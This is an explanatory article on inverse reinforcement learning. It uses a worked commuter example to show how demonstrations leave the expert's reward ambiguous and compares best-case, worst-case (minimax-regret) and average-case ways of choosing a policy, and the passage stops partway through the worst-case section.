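# Choosing a policy from expert demonstrations when the reward is unknown: best-case, worst-case and average-case objectives

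## Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of using a record of an agent's behaviour, called demonstrations, to infer the reward that the agent pursues. The agent, called the expert, can be a driver, a doctor choosing treatments or another computer program. Researchers usually want a machine to do the expert's task, often in a place where the expert never worked, but nobody can write down a numerical score for doing it well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A good driver balances many aims at once, and it may be difficult to state exactly how.

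Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Two rewards can both explain everything the expert did but lead to different actions once a road closes or a new rule applies. Someone who has only the demonstrations must therefore choose a policy without knowing which reward is correct. Three common approaches are to plan for one reward that fits the demonstrations, to guard against the most damaging reward that fits, and to average over all the rewards that fit.

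### The setting

The mathematics uses Markov decision processes, which model sequences of decisions where the next state depends only on the current state and action. An environment is a Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a start state s₀, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward r assigns a number r(s,a) to each action in each state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

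The return J(π; r) is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the policy collects:

J(π; r) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

A policy's regret under a given reward is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. A policy that is optimal under one reward has zero regret under it but can have a large regret under another.

Suppose a commuter starts each morning at home and can take the motorway, the town road or the coast road to the office. Once she arrives, every action keeps her there. To simplify the arithmetic, each day runs indefinitely, with discount factor γ = 0.9. This environment has two states and three actions. An observer who follows her for a year sees her take the motorway every time. The observer records her states and actions, but not her rewards.

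Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how they weighed traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

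If the machine only had to drive the same commute, it could copy the commuter's choices without knowing her reasons. When the motorway is shut, copying no longer helps, but the machine could plan a new route if it knew her reward.

### Three models of how the expert acts

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) followed with three algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and identified the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy, where a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They used a heuristic to choose among these rewards, picking the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from its rivals. Rawat and Rust, surveying both machine learning and the economics of consumer choice, still list degeneracy among the foundational challenges that the two fields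 share.

We can infer something about an expert's reward from demonstrations only if we assume how the expert's policy depends on that reward. This assumption is called the model of behaviour, and most of the literature uses one of three versions.

Ng and Russell assumed that the expert is optimal and so maximises return. This assumption is simple, but it cannot account for a commuter who occasionally takes the coast road for no apparent reason.

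The entropy-regularised expert maximises return plus a bonus for randomness at every step. The bonus is a constant λ > 0 times the entropy of the policy in the current state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when it picks all actions equally often. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the resulting behaviour for λ = 1, and the argument for other values is the same. For a single choice among actions with values x(a), the probabilities that maximise expected value plus λ times entropy are proportional to exp(x(a)/λ). The resulting maximum is λ log Σ exp(x(a)/λ), a smoothed version of the largest x(a). For a sequence of choices, x(a) is the reward of an action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, where the value of a state is again this smoothed maximum. Solving these equations together gives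 x(a), the "soft" long-run value of each action, and the expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp(x(a)/λ).

Economists derived the same rule differently. In their models, the decision-maker always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two models produce identical behaviour when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with unit scale and mean zero, so an observer could not tell from the data whether the commuter likes variety or is responding to random shocks.

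The softmax expert also picks actions with exponential probabilities, proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β). Here Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β > 0 sets the amount of noise. The softmax expert values each action as if all her later choices will be optimal, whereas the entropy-regularised expert's values account for the randomness of her later choices.

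### All the rewards that fit

The feasible set is the set of all rewards that explain the expert's policy under the assumed model of behaviour. Ng and Russell characterised it for the optimal expert in 2000. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) credit Metelli and co-authors (2021) with proposing to infer the whole set instead of picking one member of it. Lazzati and co-authors also stress that the set contains infinitely many rewards however many demonstrations one collects. Estimating the set from limited data is a further difficulty, so we assume for now that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly.

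The set has an explicit form, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. For any reward, let V(s) be the best return achievable from state s. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Solving for the reward, and adding and subtracting V(s), gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) + [Q(s,a) − V(s)].

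Every reward can be written this way. The expression in square brackets is the advantage of action a, the amount by which it falls short of the best action in that state. The expert's behaviour constrains the advantage and leaves V open. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, set out what replaces the bracket in each model, for an expert who visits every state:

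- for the optimal expert, 0 for the expert's action and any number ≤ 0 for every other action;
- for the entropy-regularised expert, λ log π(a|s);
- for the softmax expert, β log[ π(a|s) / max π(a′|s) ], where the maximum is over all actions a′ in that state.

In all three cases V can be any function of the state, and every reward built by the recipe belongs to the set.

In the part with V, V(s) is the return the expert expects from state s onward, and γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) is the discounted return she expects after this step. The difference is the reward this step must bring for her expected total to equal V(s). The remaining term reflects how far short the action falls in the expert's view. An optimal expert's choice has no shortfall, and we learn only that the other actions are no better. A softmax expert's favourite action has no shortfall either, but how rarely she picks each other action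 also reveals the size of its shortfall. For the entropy-regularised expert, even the favourite has a slightly negative term, because part of her value comes from the entropy bonus rather than the reward.

Suppose the observer finds that the commuter takes the motorway on 80% of mornings, the town road on 15% and the coast road on 5%. With λ = β = 1, the last term at home takes these values, shown beside those for an optimal expert who never leaves the motorway:

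| Model of behaviour | Motorway | Town road | Coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (always the motorway) | 0 | any number ≤ 0 | any number ≤ 0 |
| Entropy-regularised | −0.22 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| Softmax | 0 | −1.67 | −2.77 |

The commuter's occasional detours show that she prefers the town road to the coast road, and by how much. We couldn't learn either of these if she had taken the same route every day for a year. These conclusions are only as good as the assumed model, since they rely on the exponential rule to infer her preferences from how often she takes each road.

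The three sets also differ in dimension. In the commuter's environment, a reward consists of six numbers, one for each action in each state. The optimal-expert model leaves two values of V free, and four advantages free except for their sign, so its feasible set is a six-dimensional wedge. The other two models leave only the two values of V free, so each feasible set is a two-dimensional sheet. All three sets are unbounded because V can be arbitrarily large. The optimal expert's set also contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal under that reward.

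The freedom to choose V corresponds to potential shaping, which adds V(s) minus the discounted expected V of the next state to a reward. If the dynamics stay the same, this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next and shift every policy's return by the same V(s₀). For example, take two rewards in the commuter's feasible set that both have V(home) = 0 and give the two side roads an advantage of −1. With V(office) = 10, the motorway has a reward of −9 and each step at the office a reward of 1, so she dislikes the drive and likes her job. With V(office) = −10, the signs reverse, so she likes the drive and dislikes the job. She takes the motorway every morning in both cases. Every road ends at the office, so her choice of road does not depend on whether she wants to be there.

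Rewards in states that the expert never visits are also nearly free. Demonstrations contain no choices made there, so nothing constrains those rewards directly, though an optimal expert's behaviour still constrains them indirectly. Suppose the coast road led to a beach where each step has a reward of 5 and one can stay for ever. The beach is then worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and a commuter whose best return from home is 0 will stay away only if the coast road has a reward of −45 or less. The beach can have any reward, as long as the road's reward is low enough to offset it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state this exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Entropy-regularised and softmax experts take every action with positive probability, so they eventually reach every reachable state, and for them only the rewards of unreachable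 states are entirely free.

### When the ambiguity does harm

An infinite feasible set need not be a problem. Skalse and colleagues show this with two functions. The function f maps each reward to the data an observer would see if that reward were the true one, and g maps each reward to what the learner wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. If two rewards have the same g whenever they have the same f, the ambiguity is harmless, because every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. On this view, whether demonstrations identify a reward well enough depends on what the reward will be used for.

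Demonstrations mostly suffice for a learner who stays in the expert's environment. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal policy determines just enough about the reward to compute the optimal policies of that environment. They assume that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which every action is optimal, unless the expert takes every action with positive probability in every state. A softmax or entropy-regularised policy determines more about the reward. If the reward depends only on state and action, as it does here, such a policy determines it up to potential shaping.

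Suppose the motorway closes and nothing else changes, so the reward is as ambiguous as before. If the commuter was an optimal expert, that ambiguity is now harmful, because the town road is better under some feasible rewards and the coast road under others, and a year of demonstrations does not help choose between them. If she was a softmax expert, the ambiguity is still harmless. The feasible rewards differ only by shaping and the dynamics have not changed, so the town road is better under all of them.

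A change in the dynamics is harder to handle. Suppose the motorway reopens and roadworks turn the town road into a loop that brings the driver back home. The commuter who likes her job should take the motorway, for a return of −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, because circling for ever would give her −100. The one who likes driving should circle for ever, for a return of 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80, against 0 on the motorway. The two rewards differ only by shaping under the old dynamics, but they have different optimal policies under the new ones. Knowing exactly how often she takes each road under the old dynamics would not show which reward she has, because both rewards give the same advantages there.

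Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Suppose a road leads to a café or to the office with equal probability. A reward of 2 for the café and 0 for the office has the same average as a reward of 0 for the café and 2 for the office, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the road later leads only to the café, the first reward gives 2 and the second gives 0. In general, wherever the transition probabilities change, the expected reward in the new environment could be any number. Their proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state. For rewards of the form r(s,a), this freedom disappears, but the freedom in V remains and is enough to cause the trouble with the loop.

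One response is to shrink the feasible set. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so combining them may help little, and that demonstrations from several environments are more promising. Other researchers use several experts or add assumptions about the reward. Such extra data or assumptions seem clearly worth using when they are available. Lazzati and Metelli address the case where they are not, and the learner has to make the best decision it can from one expert's demonstrations in one environment.

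### The goal, and three substitutes for it

The learned policy will act in a target environment. It has the same states and actions as the expert's, but its transition probabilities, start state and discount factor may differ. There may also be a constraint: each action has a cost c(s,a), and the expected discounted sum of costs must not exceed a budget k. A closed motorway fits this scheme as an action with cost 1 under a budget of 0. Write J′ for the return in the target environment and Π for the set of policies that keep within the budget. The regret of a policy π in Π under a reward r is then

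Reg(π; r) = max J′(π′; r) − J′(π; r), with the maximum over all π′ in Π.

The goal is a policy with the smallest possible Reg(π; r_E), where r_E is the expert's true reward. If r_E were known, this would be an ordinary planning problem, but the demonstrations only narrow r_E down to the feasible set F. In the example with the loop, the demonstrations give no reason to favour the reward in which the commuter likes her job over the one in which she likes driving. Always taking the motorway has a regret of 0 under the first reward and 80 under the second, while always circling has regrets of 100 and 0.

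The learner therefore minimises a surrogate objective, a quantity that it can define without r_E. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods by the surrogate they use:

- The best-case objective is the regret under whichever feasible reward makes it smallest, min Reg(π; r) over r in F, and a learner can minimise it by taking any one feasible reward and planning for it.
- The worst-case objective is the regret under the feasible reward that makes it largest, max Reg(π; r) over r in a bounded part of F, since without a bound it can be infinite for every policy.
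- The average-case objective is the regret averaged over the feasible set, ∫ w(r) Reg(π; r) dr over F, where the function w gives each reward its weight.

Some methods, such as Ng and Russell's, pick a reward using an application-specific heuristic. Lazzati and Metelli put these in a separate group, close to the best case. They consider best-case methods often too optimistic and worst-case methods potentially too cautious, and favour averaging as a reasonable compromise. They also propose their own averaging method, so this ranking is better read as an argument for their approach than as a settled conclusion.

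## Best case: plan with one reward that fits

The best-case objective is a minimum over two things at once, the policy and the reward:

min Reg(π; r), over all π in Π and all r in F.

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when π is optimal for r in the target environment, so planning with any one feasible reward solves the best-case problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that most existing methods work this way, including the popular ones that learn a reward from trajectory comparisons.

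The approach is practical because a user only has to fit one reward and give it to an ordinary planner. If the target environment changes again, the user can keep the reward and redo only the planning. Skalse and colleagues showed that the choice of reward often does no harm when the learner stays in the expert's environment.

### Why the objective needs a selection rule

If the expert is optimal, the all-zero reward is feasible. Every policy has zero regret under that reward, so every policy in Π attains the minimum of the objective as literally stated, regardless of the demonstrations. A learner that picked the zero reward could send the commuter down the coast road on an ordinary morning when the motorway is open.

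Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, because dividing a reward by a thousand does not change which policies are optimal. The requirement also leaves some decisions undetermined. If the motorway closes, each side road is the better choice under some reward that meets the requirement, so choosing either road satisfies the objective.

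With a softmax expert, the best-case objective can rule out more policies, because the zero reward fits only an expert who picks all actions equally often. Suppose the town road again loops back home for the commuter who makes occasional detours. The coast road still leads to the office and returns 2.77 less than the motorway under every feasible reward, so no best-case learner would choose it. But the learner could still either take the motorway or circle for ever, depending on the reward it picks. If V(home) = 0 and V(office) = v, where her behaviour doesn't restrict v, the motorway returns 0 and circling returns −9v − 16.7, so circling is better whenever v is below about −1.86.

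A best-case method is therefore only as good as its rule for choosing a reward, and the objective does not specify that rule.

### Largest margin

The first rule, the heuristic in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measures the gap in long-run value between the expert's action and the next-best action in each state. A linear program then finds the reward that maximises the sum of these gaps. Doubling a reward doubles every gap, so the program needs a cap on the size of rewards. It also includes a penalty that favours small, simple rewards.

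Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, made the required gap depend on how wrong the alternative is. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features of the terrain, such as slope or vegetation, with weights w. If f(π) lists the expected amounts of each feature that a policy collects, the weights should satisfy

w·f(expert) + ζ ≥ w·f(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

The loss L(π) measures how far π departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places π visits that the expert did not. The slack ζ ≥ 0 allows the conditions to be violated, but adds a penalty. The method chooses small weights that keep this penalty low. Zero weights are now penalized, because they leave no gap between the expert and other policies, so the slack has to make up the full loss.

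To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly plans with the current reward plus the loss, compares the resulting path with the expert's, and shifts the weights towards the features that the expert collected more of. Every step solves a full planning problem, which was practical for Ratliff and colleagues because fast route planners already existed. In one experiment they trained the algorithm on two sets of example paths over the same map. One set kept to the road, while the other suggested someone trying to stay out of sight. The learned rewards produced the corresponding behaviour in a region of the map that the examples did not cover. This is some evidence that a single fitted reward can reproduce a preference in new places, though Ratliff and colleagues report the result only qualitatively.

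### Maximum entropy

Margins cause trouble when the expert makes mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there may be no reward under which imperfect behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They started instead from a condition that Abbeel and Ng had used: the learner should collect, on average, the same feature totals as the expert. Many distributions over paths meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, on the ground that any other would express preferences that the feature totals do not imply. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

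P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ),

where f(path) lists the path's feature totals, θ is the vector of reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

Finding this distribution means choosing the θ that makes the demonstrations most likely. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the weight on motorway miles rises as long as the expert drives more of them than the model predicts. At the maximum, the totals are equal. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the model then earns exactly the expert's return, whatever the weights are. This guarantee explains why users of the method worried so little about the ambiguity of the reward, but it holds only in the environment where the totals are equal.

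Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route's mix of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403, given the start and destination. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The destinations varied, so the planner faced slightly different problems, but the drivers and streets were the same. The experiment therefore supports the method as a way to predict behaviour but gives little evidence about how it handles changed dynamics.

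For roads with random outcomes, the 2008 method makes the approximation that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Its 2010 successor, maximum causal entropy, handles random transitions directly and gives the entropy-regularised expert described earlier.

The rule extends to neural networks with little change. If a network with parameters θ computes the reward r(s,a), the gradient becomes

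Σ [expert's visits to (s,a) − model's visits to (s,a)] × ∇r(s,a), summed over states and actions,

and ordinary backpropagation supplies the last factor. A network can represent preferences that no weighted sum of hand-made features captures. It also makes the selection rule harder to identify, since the reward that comes out may depend on the starting parameters and on when training stops.

### Most probable and smallest rewards

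Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to pick the most probable reward. A prior p(r) weights the rewards before anyone sees the demonstrations D, and the method maximises

log p(D | r) + log p(r)

by gradient steps. The first term measures how well a reward explains the behaviour, and the second decides between rewards that explain it equally well. Choi and Kim show that most earlier algorithms fit this scheme. That seems a real gain in clarity, because it turns a hidden preference among rewards into a stated prior that others can dispute. The method still plans with a single reward and discards the rest of the distribution, which averaging methods keep.

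Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the smallest reward that fits an entropy-regularised expert. The rewards that fit such an expert differ only in the function V, so they choose the V that minimises the average squared reward, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it in the long run. The minimum is unique because discounting ensures that two different functions V always produce rewards that differ by a measurable amount. The method is equivalent to removing from λ log π the part that potential shaping could have produced.

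Fitting the reward does not require repeated planning. The method first estimates the expert's policy directly from the recorded choices (behavioural cloning), then solves a least-squares problem. Belomestny and colleagues call the resulting reward a canonical representative of the rewards that fit, and do not claim that it is the expert's own.

### What the rules decide for the commuter

The commuter's case is small enough to work out by hand. Assume that every action at the office earns the same reward. For the largest margin, let her take the motorway every day, cap rewards at 1 in size and add a small penalty on size. For the other rules, use the 80%, 15% and 5% frequencies with λ = 1, and run the maximum-entropy fit by gradient steps from zero on days of equal length. For the smallest reward, let her choose evenly among the actions at the office, and give home and office both some weight.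 (In the long run she would only ever be at the office, so the original weights would ignore her choice of road.)

| Selection rule | Motorway | Town road | Coast road | Each step at the office | Choice if the motorway closes | Choice if the town road loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | tie | motorway |
| Maximum entropy | 1.48 | −0.19 | −1.29 | 0 | town road | motorway |
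| Smallest reward | 0.39 | −1.28 | −2.38 | 0 | town road | motorway |

A most-probable reward with a weak bell-shaped prior centred on zero comes out almost the same as the maximum-entropy one.

When the motorway closes, the commuter's own detours determine which route to recommend, and the margin rule produces a tie only because it assumes she made none. On the loop, by contrast, all the rules recommend the motorway because of the zero in the office column, so their agreement is not evidence for that choice. All the roads lead to the office, so its reward has no effect on how well a candidate fits. The margin rule and the smallest-reward rule set it to zero because they penalise size, and the maximum-entropy fit leaves it at zero because it starts there and the gradient is zero. Had that fit started with −3 for each step at the office, it would have matched the demonstrations equally well.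 The motorway would then have returned 1.48 − 27 = −25.5, against −1.9 for circling, and the planner would have kept her on the loop.

A preference for small rewards may be a sensible default, but someone deploying the policy should know that it takes the motorway because of this default, not because of anything the commuter was observed to do.

### What the recent convergence results prove

Two recent papers show how quickly a fitted reward settles down as demonstrations accumulate. Belomestny and colleagues bound the squared distance between their estimate and the canonical reward. If the expert's policy belongs to a class that a fixed number of parameters can describe, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. It grows in proportion to the time the process takes to forget its starting point. For a much broader class, where the expert's long-run values are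 merely smooth functions of a d-dimensional state, the rate is about

N^(−2m/(2m+d)),

where m measures the smoothness. With m = 2 and four dimensions, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data; with twelve dimensions it takes about sixteen times as much. They also prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate in N on a version of the problem in which the shaping function V is fixed in advance.

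Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. Their method looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score, entropy bonus included:

min over r of { max over π of [J(π; r) + λH(π)] − J(expert; r) },

where H(π) is the policy's expected total entropy and J is here an undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps. With unlimited data, this gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood under the entropy-regularised model. With limited data the two still agree if the transitions are certain. If the transitions are random, the likelihood problem can lose its convexity, so a search may stop at a poor solution, while the min-max problem remains convex.

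Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two errors fall as 1/n once the number of demonstrated trajectories, n, is large enough. The first is the squared error in the reward weights, which counts directions more heavily if they influence behaviour more. The second is the divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learned one, beyond what the best reward in the class would leave. Earlier bounds for comparable methods fell as 1/√n, so halving them took four times as much data instead of twice as much. A matching lower bound shows that the rate for the weights is essentially the best possible when transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly.

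Neither result reduces the ambiguity of the reward. Belomestny and colleagues prove convergence to the reward that their rule selects, which can be far from the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The commuter's problem violates this assumption if the office reward is one of the features, since changing it does not change her behaviour. One can either drop that feature, which sets the office reward to zero, or learn the weights only up to changes that do not affect behaviour. Both papers give good reasons to trust a fitted reward for imitation in the same environment. For transfer, they show that the learner will reach its chosen reward efficiently, but not whether that reward is a good choice.

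### Whether "best case" is a fair name

"Best case" is Lazzati and Metelli's label, and the designers of these methods probably would not have used it. Ratliff and colleagues present the margin as a source of robustness. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a model that assumes nothing beyond the data, and its guarantee on return in the expert's environment holds even for the least favourable weights.

Maximum entropy is also a worst-case method if the task is prediction. Suppose a forecaster who knows only the driver's average feature totals f̄ must give a probability P to every path, and the loss is −log P for the path the driver takes. With the maximum-entropy forecast, the expected loss is log Z(θ) − θ·f̄, which is the same for every driver with those totals. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the driver follows the maximum-entropy distribution, because expected loss is lowest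 when the forecast matches the driver's true distribution. The maximum-entropy forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case expected loss. Maximum causal entropy has the same property when transitions are random and the forecaster predicts each action from the history so far.

The optimism comes later, when someone takes the weights θ from the forecast and plans with them in a different environment. The caution about paths in the old environment does not extend to rewards in the new one. The label is accurate under Lazzati and Metelli's definition, which classifies methods by how they choose the policy to deploy, but it is misleading as a description of what the designers intended.

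### Assumptions, cost and the missing guarantee

A best-case method needs an at least approximately correct model of behaviour, so that the true reward lies in the feasible set. Planning with the selected reward must also produce a good policy in the target environment.

Fitting one reward and planning with it takes little computation compared with searching over the whole feasible set, but margin and maximum-entropy methods solve a planning problem at every step of the fit, rather than only once afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues kept this manageable for Pittsburgh by considering only a limited class of reasonably good routes. The least-squares rule avoids repeated planning but needs either the transition probabilities or an extra procedure to estimate the required quantities from the recorded trajectory.

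The user gets no bound on the regret under the true reward. If the selected reward and the true one differ by at most ε for every state and action, the return of any policy differs by at most ε/(1 − γ). Planning with the selected reward can overestimate the return of the chosen policy by that much and underestimate that of the best policy by as much, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε with γ = 0.9. But the feasible set is unbounded, so the demonstrations alone put no limit on ε. Lazzati and Metelli object that the popular methods give no estimate of the true loss, so a user cannot tell whether the policy is safe to deploy. They also cite experiments in which policies chosen this way failed to generalise. In the loop example, following any rule in the table would mean a regret of 73 if the commuter is a softmax expert with V(office) = −10.

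## Worst case: minimise the largest possible loss

A worst-case method supplies the bound that best-case methods lack. Let F₁ be a part of the feasible set that is bounded, so that the largest regret is finite, and that still contains the true reward. The method solves

min over π in Π of { max over r in F₁ of Reg(π; r) }.

This is the minimax-regret objective, and the case for it is short. Since the true reward r_E belongs to F₁, every policy π satisfies

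Reg(π; r_E) ≤ max over r in F₁ of Reg(π; r).

The right-hand side does not depend on which reward is true, so a user who can compute it for any policy, minimax or not, knows before deployment the most that policy can lose. Lazzati and Metelli add that demonstrations give no distribution over the feasible rewards, and a worst-case rule does not need one.

Suppose only two rewards remain possible for the commuter whose town road loops back home, one if she likes her job and one if she likes driving. Always taking the motorway has a regret of 0 if she likes her job and 80 if she likes driving. Always circling has a regret of 100 if she likes her job and 0 if she likes driving. If the planner commits to the motorway with probability q and to circling with probability 1 − q, the expected regrets are 100(1 − q) and 80q. They are equal at q = 5/9, where both are about 44.4, and any other q raises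 one of them. Taking the motorway with probability 1/9 each morning that she is at home gives the same expected returns. This policy circles on most mornings and is optimal under neither reward, but its expected regret is at most about 44.4.

Before anyone used this criterion with demonstrations, Savage suggested it for decisions in general, without endorsing it. Regan and Boutilier applied it to planning with partly known rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They describe it as a game in which a decision maker picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward that maximises the loss.

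### Regret, return and shortfall

"Worst case" can refer to three different quantities, and they lead to different policies. The first is regret against the best policy, as above. The second is the return itself, where the learner maximises the lowest return over the set:

max over π of { min over r of J′(π; r) }.

The third is the shortfall against the expert:

min over π of { max over r of [J(expert; r) − J′(π; r)] }.

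With the two rewards in the loop example, the commuter's own return in the old environment is 0 under both, and the three versions give these results:

| Quantity | Always motorway, worst case | Always circling, worst case | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret against the best policy | 80 | 100 | motorway with probability 1/9 each morning |
| Return | 0 | −100 | always motorway |
| Shortfall against the expert | 0 | 100 | always motorway |

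Minimising the shortfall means choosing the motorway, because the commuter took it. This objective leaves out the 80 she could gain by circling if she likes driving, since she never had the chance to show whether she does.

The lowest return is also a poor guide here because adding a constant to one feasible reward can change how policies rank. Adding 11 to every reward of the commuter who likes her job raises every policy's return by 110, so her preferences among policies do not change and the new reward is still feasible. But the lowest return is now 0 for the motorway and 10 for circling, which reverses their order. Regret and shortfall both subtract one return from another, so the constant cancels. Since demonstrations never reveal such constants, regret or shortfall seems the safer choice when the reward is inferred from behaviour alone.

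If the target environment is the expert's own and the expert is optimal under every reward in the set, the expert's return is the best possible, so the regret equals the shortfall. Much of the imitation literature assumes this case.

### Imitation as a game against the reward

Write d_π(s,a) for the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. The return is then a plain sum, J(π; r) = Σ d_π(s,a) r(s,a), and the shortfall in the expert's environment is

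J(expert; r) − J(π; r) = Σ [d_E(s,a) − d_π(s,a)] r(s,a),

where d_E counts the expert's visits. This expression is bilinear: it is linear in the reward when the visits are fixed, and linear in the visits when the reward is fixed. Lazzati and Metelli point out that several well-known imitation algorithms minimise its largest value over some class of rewards.

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of bounded size. The algorithm keeps a list of policies and finds the weights that maximise the expert's lead over the best policy on the list. It then adds an optimal policy for those weights to the list and repeats. Once this maximum lead is small, some mixture of the listed policies falls short of the expert by at most that amount under every reward in the class, including the true one, even though the true reward remains unknown.

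*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) changed the class of rewards by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer has to know which features are good. This allows a learner to beat the expert. Suppose the expert collects totals of 3 and 2 on two features, and another policy collects 4 and 3. Every allowed weighting puts that policy ahead by exactly 1. If weights could be negative, an adversary could put −1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and the same policy would fall 1 short. The safest choice would then be to match the expert's totals exactly.

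*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a neural network, called a discriminator, as the adversary. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns a reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. With a perfect discriminator, the learner minimises the distance between its own distribution of state-action pairs and the expert's, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The original version also gives the learner an entropy bonus. Once the two distributions match, an ideal discriminator gives every pair the same score, which leaves no reward that a planner could use in another environment.

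Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, find that the same minimax problem underlies these methods and LPAL, a linear-programming version by Syed and co-authors (2008). They also point out that LPAL and GAIL can misjudge the expert's visits, because both estimate them from how often each state appears in the data, and demonstrators do not always record states in proportion to how often they visit them. A teacher may concentrate on the difficult ones. Doko and colleagues construct an environment with two states in which the data contain one correct action for each, so copying those actions would be perfect. Both methods try to match the equal state counts and return a policy whose visits are an even mix of the expert's and those of a different policy.

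### Why regret is harder than shortfall

Regret replaces the fixed expert with the best policy for whichever reward the adversary picks:

max over r of { max over π′ of J′(π′; r) − J′(π; r) }.

Each J′(π′; r) is linear in r, so their maximum over π′ is convex (bowl-shaped), and subtracting the linear J′(π; r) keeps it convex. Minimising a convex function is usually easy because every downhill path leads to the bottom. The adversary has to maximise a convex function, which Lazzati and Metelli give as the reason the problem is generally hard.

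The commuter's loop shows the difficulty in one dimension. Suppose V(home) stays at 0, the side roads' advantage stays at −1, and V(office) = v ranges from −10 to 10. The policy that takes the motorway with probability 1/9 has zero regret at v = −1.1, and its regret rises in both directions to 44.4 at each end. A search that climbs from the middle reaches one end without showing whether the other is higher. We can check both ends in one dimension, but a 10 × 10 grid with five actions has 500 reward values. If each lies between −1 and 1, the box of rewards has 2⁵⁰⁰ corners, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The constraints from the demonstrations remove some of these corners but create new ones.

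Another exact approach lists the rival policies instead of the rewards. For each rival, a linear program finds the reward under which it beats the chosen policy by the most. Only rivals that are optimal for some reward matter, and Regan and Boutilier devised an algorithm to find them. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents a variant of this search that avoids linear programming. A better search helps only when there are few such rivals. The paper credits Xu and Mannor (2009), along with Regan and Boutilier, with bringing minimax regret to planning with imprecise rewards, and it treats computing the minimax policy as intractable in general.

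The problem becomes easy if the set contains only a few rewards, or is the convex hull of a few (all their weighted averages). Suppose these are r₁ to r_N. Solve N planning problems to find the best return B_i under each reward, then minimise t subject to

t ≥ B_i − Σ d_π(s,a) r_i(s,a) for every i.

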